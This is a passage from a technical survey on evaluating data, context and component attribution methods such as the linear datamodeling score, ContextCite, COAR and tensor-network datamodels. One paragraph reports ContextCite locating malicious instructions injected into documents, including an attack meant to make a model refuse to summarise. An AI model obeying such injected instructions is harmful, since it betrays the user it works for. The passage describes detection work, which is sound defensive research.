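Correcting for noise requires at least two runs per subset, since noise can't be estimated from a single run. The estimate can also go wrong when noise makes up nearly all the variance, because the variance left after subtracting the noise may be close to zero or negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let this remainder fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double the correlation.

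In theory, the correction also makes better use of extra training runs. By Vary and colleagues' bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many runs with the correction, compared with about eight times as many with ordinary averaging, even if the evaluator chooses the best R each time. On CIFAR-10, correcting scores from two runs per subset left much less bias than averaging 20 runs without a correction.

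The reported two- to five-fold saving applies to the standard LDS with R = 5, which still includes attenuation. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two runs per subset, then divide the correlation by √(1 + λ/5) to estimate the score that five runs would give. On the three datasets, this was as accurate as using five runs and needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings. Restoring the attenuation makes new results comparable with published ones. For new benchmarks, the noise-free score is more informative if the aim is to explain the expected output over training runs rather than the output of one particular model.

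### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution methods can be random too. Many compute their scores from a particular trained model, so training with a different seed changes the scores. TRAK also compresses gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, relies on random sampling. Researchers often reduce this noise by averaging the scores from an *ensemble* of E independent runs.

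If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of a method's predictions, noise divides its correlation by approximately √(1 + c/E). This has the same form as the factor for retraining noise, but c is different for each method and can therefore change the ranking. Suppose that method A would reach 0.50 without noise and has c = 3, while method B would reach 0.40 and has c = 0.2:

| Ensemble size | Method A | Method B |
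|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Method B scores higher when each method is run once, but method A scores higher when each is run ten times. Correcting for retraining noise would not show which method is better, because that noise comes from the models used for testing.

Whether evaluators should remove attribution noise depends on how people will use the scores. Someone who can run method A only once will get the noisy scores, so 0.25 is a fair measure of what they will get. A researcher asking which method could do best with plenty of computing power would want the results for larger ensembles. In either case, evaluators need to report the ensemble size and how many trained models each method used.

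Vary and colleagues show how to predict the performance of larger ensembles from small ones. They estimate c from the differences between ensemble members and use it to scale the measured correlation. Predictions from two members were usually within 0.008 of the measured values, but the version of TRAK that computes each set of scores from a single model needed five members on CIFAR-10 because its scores were so noisy.

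### Too few subsets

Using a small number of subsets introduces a bias even if there is no other noise. With M independently drawn subsets and no ties, the expected value of the sample Spearman correlation is

[(M − 2)ρ + 3τ] / (M + 1),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets and τ is the Kendall correlation. The sample value is therefore, on average, a mixture of the two. At M = 2, it is pure Kendall, because the predictions and outputs can only put the two subsets in the same order or in opposite orders. As M grows, the Kendall part fades.

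Kendall correlations are usually closer to zero than Spearman correlations, so the bias generally makes methods look worse. If ρ = 0.30 and τ = 0.20, the expected score is 0.273 with ten subsets and 0.297 with 100. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces random error but not the bias. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vary and colleagues, bias was the largest part of the remaining error.

The remedy is to compute both correlations from the same data and remove the Kendall part:

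corrected Spearman = [(M + 1) × sample Spearman − 3 × sample Kendall] / (M − 2).

This needs at least three subsets but no extra training. On CIFAR-10, it was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary estimate was with 96, when both were compared with the score on all 300 available subsets.

The bias can differ between methods, since two methods with the same Spearman correlation can have different Kendall correlations. But at M = 100 the Kendall part has a weight of only 3%, so chance is a bigger concern. For a single query and a method with no predictive power, the correlation over 100 subsets has a standard error of about 0.10. Averaging over queries reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, because every query relies on the same subsets and training runs.

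A particular draw of subsets may also favor one method over another. Park and colleagues account for this uncertainty with confidence intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the subsets. To compare two methods, evaluators can calculate the difference between their scores on each resample. This is usually more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because an unusual set of subsets often raises or lowers both scores together.

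## Using the datamodeling score for inputs and components

The LDS doesn't have to involve training, and researchers have applied it, or a closely related metric, to the text in a prompt and to the parts of a model. Much of this work comes from the group that developed datamodels and TRAK, and Aleksander Mądry co-authored both of the main examples.

### Sentences in a prompt

Language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt, known as the *context*. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to find which parts of the context, usually sentences, led a model to write a particular statement. They delete some of the sentences, keep the model's original answer fixed, and compute the probability of the statement given what remains. This takes one forward pass and no random sampling of words, so the same subset of sentences always gives the same probability.

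Their method, also called ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Compute the probability of the statement and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat with new random subsets, usually 32 to 256 in total.
4. Fit a linear regression with the same kind of penalty as a datamodel, and use the coefficients as scores.

The penalty helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

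Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries (32 sentences per context on average), questions that require several documents (42) and questions about whole Wikipedia articles (166). They compared it with leave-one-out scores, average attention weights, gradient norms and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the statement. Besides the LDS, they used the *top-k drop*, which is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the k highest-scored sentences are removed. For example, if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is log 10, or about 2.3. The top-k drop for a given k is one point on a deletion curve.

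With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline on both metrics. Attention weights came close on the language model Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out scores have the best possible top-1 drop by definition, but they need one forward pass per sentence, which averages 166 passes for the Wikipedia articles.

### Subsets of different sizes

Park and colleagues used training subsets of equal size. ContextCite's sampling produces subsets of different sizes, which changes which scores get a high LDS. In the three-unit example, leave-one-out scores and average marginal effects had opposite LDS values, +1 and −1, and swapped them when the subset size changed. Over all eight subsets, leave-one-out scores have an LDS of 0.57 and average marginal effects have an LDS of 0.81.

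Average marginal effects do well here because they equal the regression coefficients when every unit has an independent 1/2 chance of inclusion, given enough subsets and no penalty. Each coefficient is then the mean output with the unit minus the mean output without it. ContextCite therefore estimates roughly this quantity, using log-odds as the output. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to approximate every leave-one-out value with few calls to the model, so its scores could estimate those values accurately and still have a lower LDS.

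Varying subset sizes also penalise scores that are never quite zero. Suppose a statement depends on one sentence out of 166, and a similarity method gives that sentence 1 and each of the others 0.1. If every subset contains exactly 83 sentences, the irrelevant sentences add almost the same amount each time, and the summed scores have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the output. If each sentence is instead included independently with probability 1/2, the number of irrelevant sentences varies, and the correlation falls to 0.61. The penalty is fair if the scores are meant to estimate effects, but irrelevant to someone who only wants to find the sentence that matters. It may explain part of the gap between ContextCite and baselines such as attention, which give some weight to nearly every sentence.

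### Who has adopted the practice

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the same two metrics to evaluate AT2. This method learns one coefficient per attention head from ablations on a set of training examples, then scores new contexts from attention weights alone. They apply it to documents and to the reasoning that some models write before answering, with parts of that reasoning as the units. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run new ablations for every example. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists the top-k drop and the LDS as the existing metrics for context attribution.

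*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the top-k drop but not the LDS. It also measures how much the answer's meaning changes when the model writes a new answer without the top-scored passages. This addresses a weakness shared by the LDS and the top-k drop, since the probability of the original wording can fall even if the model would express the same answer in other words.

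### Filters and weight vectors

Shah and colleagues test component attributions in much the same way. They fit their method, COAR, to outputs measured after ablating random groups of components. They then correlate its predictions for new random groups with the measured outputs, which gives a Pearson version of the LDS. They report the share of components ablated, so ablating 5% corresponds to a subset fraction of 0.95.

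| Model | Units | Share ablated for fitting | Average correlation on new groups, by share ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 at 5% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

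On the ResNet-50, leave-one-out was the best of four baselines, with a correlation of 0.34. The others were a gradient estimate of the leave-one-out effect and two adaptations of integrated gradients. COAR used 100,000 ablations for this model, while leave-one-out needs 22,720, one per filter. But COAR still did better with a fifth of its 100,000 ablations, so the extra computation doesn't explain its lead.

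Later work on components varies more in how it evaluates attributions. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also fits a linear model to random ablations, 10,000 per sample, and checks it on held-out ones with Pearson correlation and explained variance. It ablates 75% of the attention heads each time, far more than COAR does. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ablates or restores the top-ranked heads and neurons step by step, as in deletion and insertion curves, instead of using random subsets.

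*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports Spearman correlations that look like LDS values but come from a different test. It compares each component's score with the damage from knocking out that component, and finds average correlations within layers of 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for attention. Because the correlation is computed across individual components, the test doesn't require summing scores over subsets, as the LDS does. In the toy example, leave-one-out scores would get a correlation of 1 on such a test.

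### The same formula on three targets

| | Training data: TRAK on CIFAR-10 | Context: ContextCite | Components: COAR on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 50,000 images | 32 to 166 sentences on average | 22,720 filters |
| Removal | Train without them | Delete them from the prompt | Set their weights to zero |
| Cost of one output | Five training runs | One forward pass | One forward pass |
| Noise from random seeds | Large | None | None |
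| Share of units kept | 50% | About 50% | 95% |
| Chance that two given units are both missing | 25% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Correlation | Spearman | Spearman | Pearson |

Forward passes take so little compute that people can check individual explanations, whereas checking one prediction by retraining would take as much compute as a small benchmark. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users hold out a few ablations of their own prompt and compute the LDS on them before trusting the scores. They expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and this check could reveal that failure.

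A context has far fewer units than a training set, but a model may not. The vision transformer in Shah and colleagues' study has 82,944 components, more than the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The number of units also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the material. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, ContextCite's LDS was lower, though it still matched or beat the baselines. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

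Shah and colleagues chose the share of components to keep so that ablating the rest would change the model's outputs without ruining them. A network with half of its filters set to zero may not work at all, whereas a model trained on half of its dataset is still a normal model, and half of a document is still text, even if some sentences no longer make sense. Ablating 15% substantially reduced the accuracy of the ResNets but not that of the vision transformer, and ablating 1% had little effect on the ResNet-18. They chose to ablate 10% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for both ImageNet models.

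The fraction of units ablated affects which components look important. With 5% of the units ablated at random, two redundant attention heads are both missing in about one subset out of 400. With 75% ablated, they are both missing in more than half. COAR's scores and the head scores from the vision-language study therefore measure importance under different conditions, and two redundant heads could rank low in one and high in the other.

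Shah and colleagues also tried halving activations instead of setting them to zero. On the ResNet-18, the correlation then stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1% and 40%. Scores fitted with halved activations also predicted the effects of zero ablation. For prompts, evaluators can delete a sentence or replace it with a placeholder. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a prompt mentions John, then Charlie, and then what "he" does, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

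### Why 0.8 and 0.4 are not comparable

Suppose that a component method has a correlation of 0.8 and a training-data method has 0.4. Retraining noise alone could account for the difference, because it lowers the training-data score but doesn't affect the component score. We therefore can't conclude from these scores alone that researchers understand how the model's components produce its outputs better than they understand how its training data do. For the median CIFAR-10 image, by the formula of Vary and colleagues, a measured correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 0.84 without noise if there is one training run per subset, and to 0.52 if there are five.

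Correcting for noise would not remove differences in how hard the prediction is. With the same attribution scores, GPT-2's correlation rises from 0.83 to 0.89 when the test ablates 1% of the components instead of 5%. The scores were fitted at 2.5%, so a closer match to the fitting conditions can't explain the rise. The correlation probably rises because the effects of smaller changes to a network are closer to additive. An evaluator could therefore get a higher correlation by ablating fewer components.

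Correlation also doesn't measure how much the output changes. Suppose ablating random components changes a margin by a standard deviation of 0.2, and removing random halves of the training data changes it by a standard deviation of 3. A component method with a correlation of 0.8 accounts for a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while a training-data method with a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The training-data method predicts much larger changes despite its lower correlation.

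Additive attribution scores can get a low datamodeling score even when v(S) is known perfectly. In the toy example, units a and b interact, so the best additive scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the outputs over the eight subsets. For a real model, the limit depends on the target, the units and the subset fraction, so a score of 0.8 may be near the limit in one setting and far below it in another.

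Comparing methods on the same target avoids most of these problems, because every method predicts the same outputs. Comparing COAR's 0.65 with leave-one-out's 0.34 is therefore more informative than comparing it with TRAK's 0.271 on CIFAR-10, since TRAK attributes to training data rather than components. A comparison across targets could report how close each method comes to the best additive fit on its target, after correcting for noise. This would measure the quality of the methods but wouldn't show which target explains the output better, since the outputs are responses to different interventions.

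### Fitting and testing on the same kind of ablation

COAR and ContextCite learn from random ablations, and the LDS also tests them on random ablations. Leave-one-out scores don't have this advantage. On the ResNet-50, the test removes 1,136 filters at once, so a leave-one-out score can exactly measure the effect of removing its own filter and still contribute to a poor prediction.

Shah and colleagues measured the advantage of matching by fitting COAR to the ResNet-50 twice, ablating 5% of the filters in one case and 10% in the other. The scores fitted at 5% predicted the effects of small ablations better, and those fitted at 10% predicted the effects of large ones better. An evaluator could therefore reverse the ranking of these two versions by changing the share of filters ablated in the test.

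The high correlation can be defended as a success because these methods are meant to predict the effects of new ablations. Shah and colleagues define their task as predicting the output after any subset of components is ablated, and they test on subsets that the regression has not seen. By that standard, leave-one-out fails because it does not predict those outputs well. This defense is sound but limited, because the definition covers *any* subset while each test draws subsets of one size. Shah and colleagues partly address this by testing at several sizes, and COAR beat the baselines at all of them.

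ContextCite's results on the top-k drop give better evidence, because that test removes only one, three or five chosen sentences, while the method learned from subsets with about half of the sentences missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared it with Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar regression but gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. Kernel SHAP's weighting is closer to the conditions of the top-k drop, yet ContextCite did better, especially with few ablations, so fitting a method under conditions closer to the test's doesn't guarantee a better score.

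Targeted edits provide another check, since people rarely want to delete a random 5% of a network. Shah and colleagues used COAR's scores to choose eight filters in the ResNet-50 whose removal cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. In a ResNet-18 trained to call any image with a small blue square an aeroplane, removing 25 filters chosen this way raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. These edits show that the scores are useful for targeted removals, but not whether leave-one-out scores would have worked as well.

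The practical test of ContextCite was finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, it gave the highest score to the injected text 90 times. On two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% and 85% of the time. One miss was arguably correct. The attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack.

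## The assumption that effects add up

The LDS and the correlations that Shah and colleagues report for components both rely on predicting the output for a subset by adding up its members' scores. These predictions can be wrong even when every score is exact, because removing two units together can change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Deletion curves and the brittleness test don't assume that effects add up, since they use only the order of the scores.

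### What a sum leaves out

Let z_i be 1 if the subset S contains unit i and 0 if it doesn't. Every value function then has exactly one expansion of the form

v(S) = c_∅ + Σ_i c_i z_i + Σ_{i<j} c_ij z_i z_j + Σ_{i<j<k} c_ijk z_i z_j z_k + …

This is a *multilinear polynomial*, meaning that no variable appears squared. The coefficients come from repeated subtraction: c_i = v({i}) − v(∅), and c_ij = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). They are the same quantities as the Δ_u in Hama and colleagues' formula for the insertion curve. For the three-unit example, the expansion is

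v(S) = z_a + z_b + 0.4 z_c − z_a z_b,

where the last term cancels the second 1 when a and b are both present.

A sum of fixed scores plus a constant can match the constant and the single-unit terms but none of the products. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* calls the number of units in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient the *interaction degree*. An additive function has degree at most 1, and the toy example has degree 2. The paper points out that this limit also applies to sophisticated scores. Influence functions and TRAK may use gradients, curvature or many trained models to compute a score, but adding up fixed scores still means that each unit contributes the same amount to every subset that includes it. Recomputing the scores after each removal would avoid the problem but take much more computation.

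### The best possible sum

Suppose an evaluator keeps each unit independently with probability 1/2, so that all subsets are equally likely, and looks for the additive prediction θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i z_i with the smallest mean squared error. Because the z_i are independent, the least-squares coefficient for unit i is

θ_i = Cov(v, z_i) / Var(z_i).

The variance of z_i is 1/4. Let m_1 be the mean of v over the subsets that contain unit i, and m_0 the mean over those that don't. Then E[v z_i] = m_1/2 and E[v] = (m_1 + m_0)/2, so

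Cov(v, z_i) = m_1/2 − (m_1 + m_0)/4 = (m_1 − m_0)/4, and therefore θ_i = m_1 − m_0.

Each subset without unit i can be paired with the same subset plus i, so m_1 − m_0 is the average marginal effect of unit i, which is its Banzhaf value. For unit a in the toy example, m_1 = 1.2 and m_0 = 0.7, so the Banzhaf value is 0.5, as before.

In the toy example, the averages therefore reach a Pearson correlation of 0.85, the maximum for additive scores, while the leave-one-out scores reach only 0.42. The averages explain 73% of the variance in v, and the other 27% comes from the product z_a z_b.

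The same argument works if the evaluator keeps each unit with some other probability t. The best coefficient is then

θ_i(t) = Σ_{A containing i} c_A t^(|A|−1),

where the sum runs over all sets A that contain unit i. For unit a this is 1 − t. It approaches the leave-one-out score of 0 when the evaluator removes almost nothing, and the unit-alone score of 1 when the evaluator removes almost everything. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses the same curve to read off several kinds of score, including the Shapley value, which is its average over t from 0 to 1. If an evaluator keeps 95% of the units, as in COAR's ResNet-50 test, the best score for unit a is only 0.05.

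### Redundancy and joint necessity

Two simple cases with two units have opposite interactions:

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), v(a), v(b), v(ab) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Expansion | z_a + z_b − z_a z_b | z_a z_b |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Each unit alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average marginal effects | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Correlation of the best sum with v | 0.82 | 0.82 |

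The average marginal effects are the same for the redundant pair and the necessary pair, although deleting one unit does nothing in the first case and destroys the output in the second. The LDS doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the best sums correlate equally well with both functions. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, but their totals are wrong. They predict a loss of 0 for deleting the redundant pair and 2 for deleting the necessary pair, when the true loss is 1 in both.

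If the output depends on k units in either of these ways, the best sum explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance. This is 67% for two units, 43% for three and 16% for five.

Large groups of duplicates can nevertheless make an additive prediction look more accurate than it is. Suppose that ten interchangeable copies replace units a and b in the toy example. A random half-size subset lacks all ten only about once in 1,024 draws, so nearly all the variation in v comes from unit c, and the best additive correlation rises from 0.85 to 0.99. Each copy scores about 0.002, so the sum predicts that deleting all ten will lower the output by 0.02, but the true drop is 1. A high correlation on random subsets is therefore poor evidence that the scores can predict the effect of deleting every copy of something, such as all the training documents that state a particular fact.

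### Tasks that need several facts

Joint necessity arises naturally when a question requires a model to combine facts from different training sources. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* considers m queries and writes P_q for the set of training groups that hold the facts needed for query q. It assumes that a model answers a query correctly exactly when its training data include all of those groups. Average accuracy is then

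v(S) = (1/m) Σ_q Π_{i∈P_q} z_i.

The paper's main theorem is that the interaction degree of this function equals the size of the largest P_q. If a question needs four facts from four different groups, the expansion contains a product of four variables, which neither an additive model nor a model limited to pairs can represent. Such functions can have a short description, because the theorem also shows that the *CP rank* of v is at most m. The CP rank is the smallest number of products of the form Π_i (α_i + β_i z_i) that add up to v. With eight groups and two queries that each need four different groups, two products with 32 parameters in total replace a table of 256 values.

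The all-or-nothing assumption is an idealisation, because a real model sometimes answers correctly by chance or has already learned the fact elsewhere. The paper tests the idea by fitting two low-rank forms to measured retraining outcomes. TNDM-CP adds up products as above, and TNDM-TT multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each training group.

In the main experiment, small transformers learn to chain additions modulo 31, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to a starting number. There are 24 optional training groups. Each sequence of additions depends on two relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups. The researchers trained a new transformer for every subset, recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, and tested the fitted models on 256 new subsets. The first two columns give squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. The last two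 give the typical error in the predicted effect of a removal, for models fitted to 1,024 subsets.

| Fitted model | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets | Remove all groups for one relation | Remove one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset size only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
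| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

Doubling the data hardly helped the linear model, which suggests that its form limited its accuracy. A calculation supports this. If the outcome were 1 when a subset covers both relations and 0 otherwise, the best-fitting sum of individual effects would leave exactly 60% of the variance across random half-size subsets unexplained. The fitted linear model left 67% unexplained, even though it included an adjustment for subset size.

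The size-only model treats all 24 groups alike, yet it was among the best at predicting the effect of removing a single group. Removing one of three interchangeable groups changes little, so a model that predicts almost no effect does well. When all three groups were removed at once, the size-only model did worse than the linear one. Evaluators who tested only single removals would therefore have preferred the size-only model, even though it can't show which groups matter.

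These results come from a task built to contain strong interactions. TNDM-TT also had some advantage because the researchers used the known assignment of relations to groups when proposing orders for its chain. TNDM-CP doesn't depend on the order, so its result is cleaner evidence. A low-rank form doesn't guarantee success, since a tree-shaped version scored 0.766 with 1,024 subsets, worse than the linear model.

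On less artificial tasks, the error from assuming that effects add up varied. For a simple classifier of news articles trained on subsets of ten groups, the linear model left 48% to 52% of the variance unexplained, and TNDM-TT left 3% to 4%. Each group held part of one topic's articles, so one likely reason is that the classifier lost a topic completely when all of that topic's groups were missing. The gap was much smaller for the language model Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on documents linking sports with kinds of music. The linear model left 42% of the variance unexplained and a single TNDM-CP fit left 33%, with substantial variation between splits.

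Interactions can also change during training. In an experiment with arithmetic expressions, researchers split the training examples into eight groups and trained on all 256 subsets. For expressions with five operators, the share of variance that no sum of group effects could explain reached about 66%, then fell to about 22% by the end of training. Two random halves of the five-operator examples reinforced each other around the time the models learned the task, but were redundant at the final checkpoint. Additive scores could therefore look poor at one checkpoint and good at another, even with the same data and method.

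### Reducing a model of subsets to one score per unit

A method may capture interactions correctly but lose them when its results are reduced to one score per unit. An appendix to *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example with four training groups, where a subset succeeds if it contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so adding the scores predicts 1/2 for every pair of groups, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS on these pairs is undefined because the predictions never vary, even though the Shapley values are exact. A model that included the rule would predict all six outcomes correctly.

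The appendix then repeats the comparison on a retraining task with eight groups, where each sequence needs three relations and two groups teach each relation. The researchers fitted several models to 128 subsets and tested them on new subsets of four groups. For each model, they compared the LDS computed from its Shapley values with the Spearman correlation for its own predictions.

| Fitted model | LDS | Direct prediction |
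|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| Radial kernel (a smooth non-linear regression) | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.282 | 0.571 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.358 | 0.697 |

By the LDS, the non-linear models look at most slightly better than linear ones, and TNDM-CP falls below the linear model even though its direct predictions are far better. That reversal is weak evidence because TNDM-CP's LDS varied a lot between repeats, but the general drop on the LDS is large and affects every non-linear model. The LDS had little room to be higher. If the outcome depended only on whether a subset covered all three relations, additive scores could reach a Pearson correlation of at most 0.53 on these subsets.

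The paper concludes that the LDS is not enough on its own to evaluate a non-linear datamodel. This is not a reason to avoid it for methods that output only one score per unit, because the test then uses all of their output.

The loss also affects people who use scores to choose a set. In a version with 12 groups, a cubic model ranked whole sets of four groups by predicted outcome, and its three best sets covered all the required relations every time. When the researchers instead took the three groups with the highest Shapley values from the same kind of model, they covered all the relations only 20% of the time. Choosing three groups is harder than choosing four because it leaves no room for a duplicate, but choosing by individual scores can also select two groups that teach the same thing. Exact leave-one-out scores could not help because every group had a substitute, which made all the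 scores zero.

Deleting an influential example may have little effect if similar examples remain, so the most influential set to delete has to include those substitutes. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 20,000 instruction-following examples and removed the top-scored ones in stages. They saw a significant difference between their method and a rival only after removing at least 5,000 examples, a quarter of the dataset. Redundancy would explain why smaller deletions didn't show a significant difference, though they didn't test that explanation.

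### Backup heads, pixels and words

In a neural network, a component may become active only after another one fails. Suppose that one attention head normally contributes 3 to the output and a second head contributes nothing, but the second supplies 2.5 when the first is ablated. The expansion is

v(S) = 3z_1 + 2.5z_2 − 2.5z_1 z_2.

Ablating the first head alone lowers performance by 0.5 and ablating the second alone has no effect, so leave-one-out scores predict a drop of 0.5 when both are ablated. The actual drop is 3. If an evaluator freezes the second head at its normal activation while ablating the first, the second can't compensate as a backup, and the first head gets a score of 3. Both scores for the first head are exact, but only the 0.5 includes the effect of changes in the rest of the network.

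This is why single ablations did so much worse than joint ablations at finding IOI's backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Random ablation tests like COAR's rarely remove both a given head and its backup, so an additive score can do well on them and still miss the relationship between the two heads.

Song and colleagues found that removing random rectangles from images lowered accuracy far more than removing scattered pixels, which is evidence that pixels interact. If the effects of pixels simply added up, the two kinds of removal should lower accuracy by similar amounts, except that rectangles cover the centre of an image more often.

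Words can also be redundant, like "great" and "liked" in a favourable review, or change each other's meaning. Suppose a classifier gives −1 to "bad", 0.5 to "not bad", and 0 to both "not" and an empty text. The best additive scores are −0.25 for "bad" and 0.75 for "not", although "not" has no effect alone.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* also measured interactions between worked examples in a prompt, without changing the language model. On a coin-flip task with eight examples, the linear model was worse than predicting the mean, regardless of how many subsets of the examples were used to fit it. When TNDM-TT was fitted to half of the 256 subsets, its error was 0.46 times that of predicting the mean, but with fewer subsets it was also worse than the mean.

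The gains were much smaller when each prompt contained four examples from a pool of 500. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the linear model's typical error was 0.285 and the best non-linear model's was 0.265. The pool has 124,750 possible pairs of examples, and 800 prompts contain at most 4,800 of them. The examples may have interacted in ways that no model could learn from so few observations.

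### Scores on the wrong scale

Even if the true effects add up perfectly, one badly scaled score can make the sum wrong. Suppose that one unit out of 100 has an effect of 2 and each of the others has an effect of 1. A method gets every score right except the largest, which it reports as 100. The order is unchanged, so every top-k test and deletion curve gives the same result as with the correct scores. But if random subsets include each unit independently with probability 1/2, the predicted total depends almost entirely on whether the subset contains that one unit, and the Pearson correlation between predicted and true totals falls from 1 to 0.29.

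Spearman correlation is less affected and falls only to about 0.66, because the mistake splits the subsets into two blocks and the order within each block is still correct. Several badly scaled scores of different sizes would lower it further, because together they would determine most of the order. A method can therefore rank first on a removal test and do poorly on the LDS even when there are no interactions.

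Pan and colleagues offer some evidence on how much scale matters. Their method trains many slightly perturbed copies of a model and scores a training example by the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across the copies. Examples whose losses vary widely can get large scores for that reason alone. Replacing covariance with correlation puts all the examples on the same scale. On CIFAR-10, this raised the LDS for two versions of the method, from 0.124 to 0.130 and from 0.081 to 0.109, and left a third at 0.126. They attribute the improvement to giving less weight to examples with unusually large gradients.

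The change also altered which images ranked highest, so this isn't a clean example of spoiling the sum while leaving the ranking intact. In the illustration, the new top images resembled the query more closely than the old ones did.

Neither correlation shows whether the predicted effects are the right size overall, so someone who wants to know how much a deletion will change the loss needs to compare the predictions directly with measured outputs, using squared error or a similar metric.

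### Where sums predict well

The strongest practical argument for additive scores is that representing interactions takes many more parameters. The training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, so even a model of pairwise interactions is impractical without further structure. The tensor network experiments avoided this problem by using a few large groups or by limiting each prompt to four examples.

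Additive predictions also become more accurate when the evaluator removes only a few units. If each unit stays with probability t, the variance from single-unit terms is proportional to t(1 − t), and the variance from pairs is proportional to the square of t(1 − t). This factor is 0.25 when half the units stay and about 0.01 when 99% stay. In the toy example, the share of variance that a sum can't explain falls from 27% to 6%.

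*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained very accurate predictions under these conditions. The method computes the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of each training example, then adds up the derivatives for the removed examples. Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of the training data and fixed the random seed so that retraining noise couldn't lower the correlation. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured losses had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the existing methods' predictions to plot them on the same chart.

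The result depends on training being *smooth*, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth and that no additive method can work well for them. They add that researchers can often adapt a routine to make it smooth.

Adding up scores can also be useful for predicting the effects of larger removals. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed influence functions with a slower, more accurate solver and tested them on random subsets containing half the training data. The LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions based on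 the EK-FAC approximation. Both methods predict by adding up scores, so much of EK-FAC's shortfall came from errors in the individual scores. Until those errors are small, modeling interactions may be the wrong way to improve predictions.

A linear fit can also estimate individual importance well even when it predicts some subsets poorly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 subsets of eight groups of news articles, which gave exact reference values. With 128 observed subsets, the median error in the Banzhaf values was 17.0% for the linear model and 16.3% for the best alternative. The least-squares result predicts this, because a linear fit to random half-size subsets estimates Banzhaf values even when v contains interactions. The linear model did worse on Shapley values, with an error of 36%, compared with 12% for a method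 designed to estimate them.

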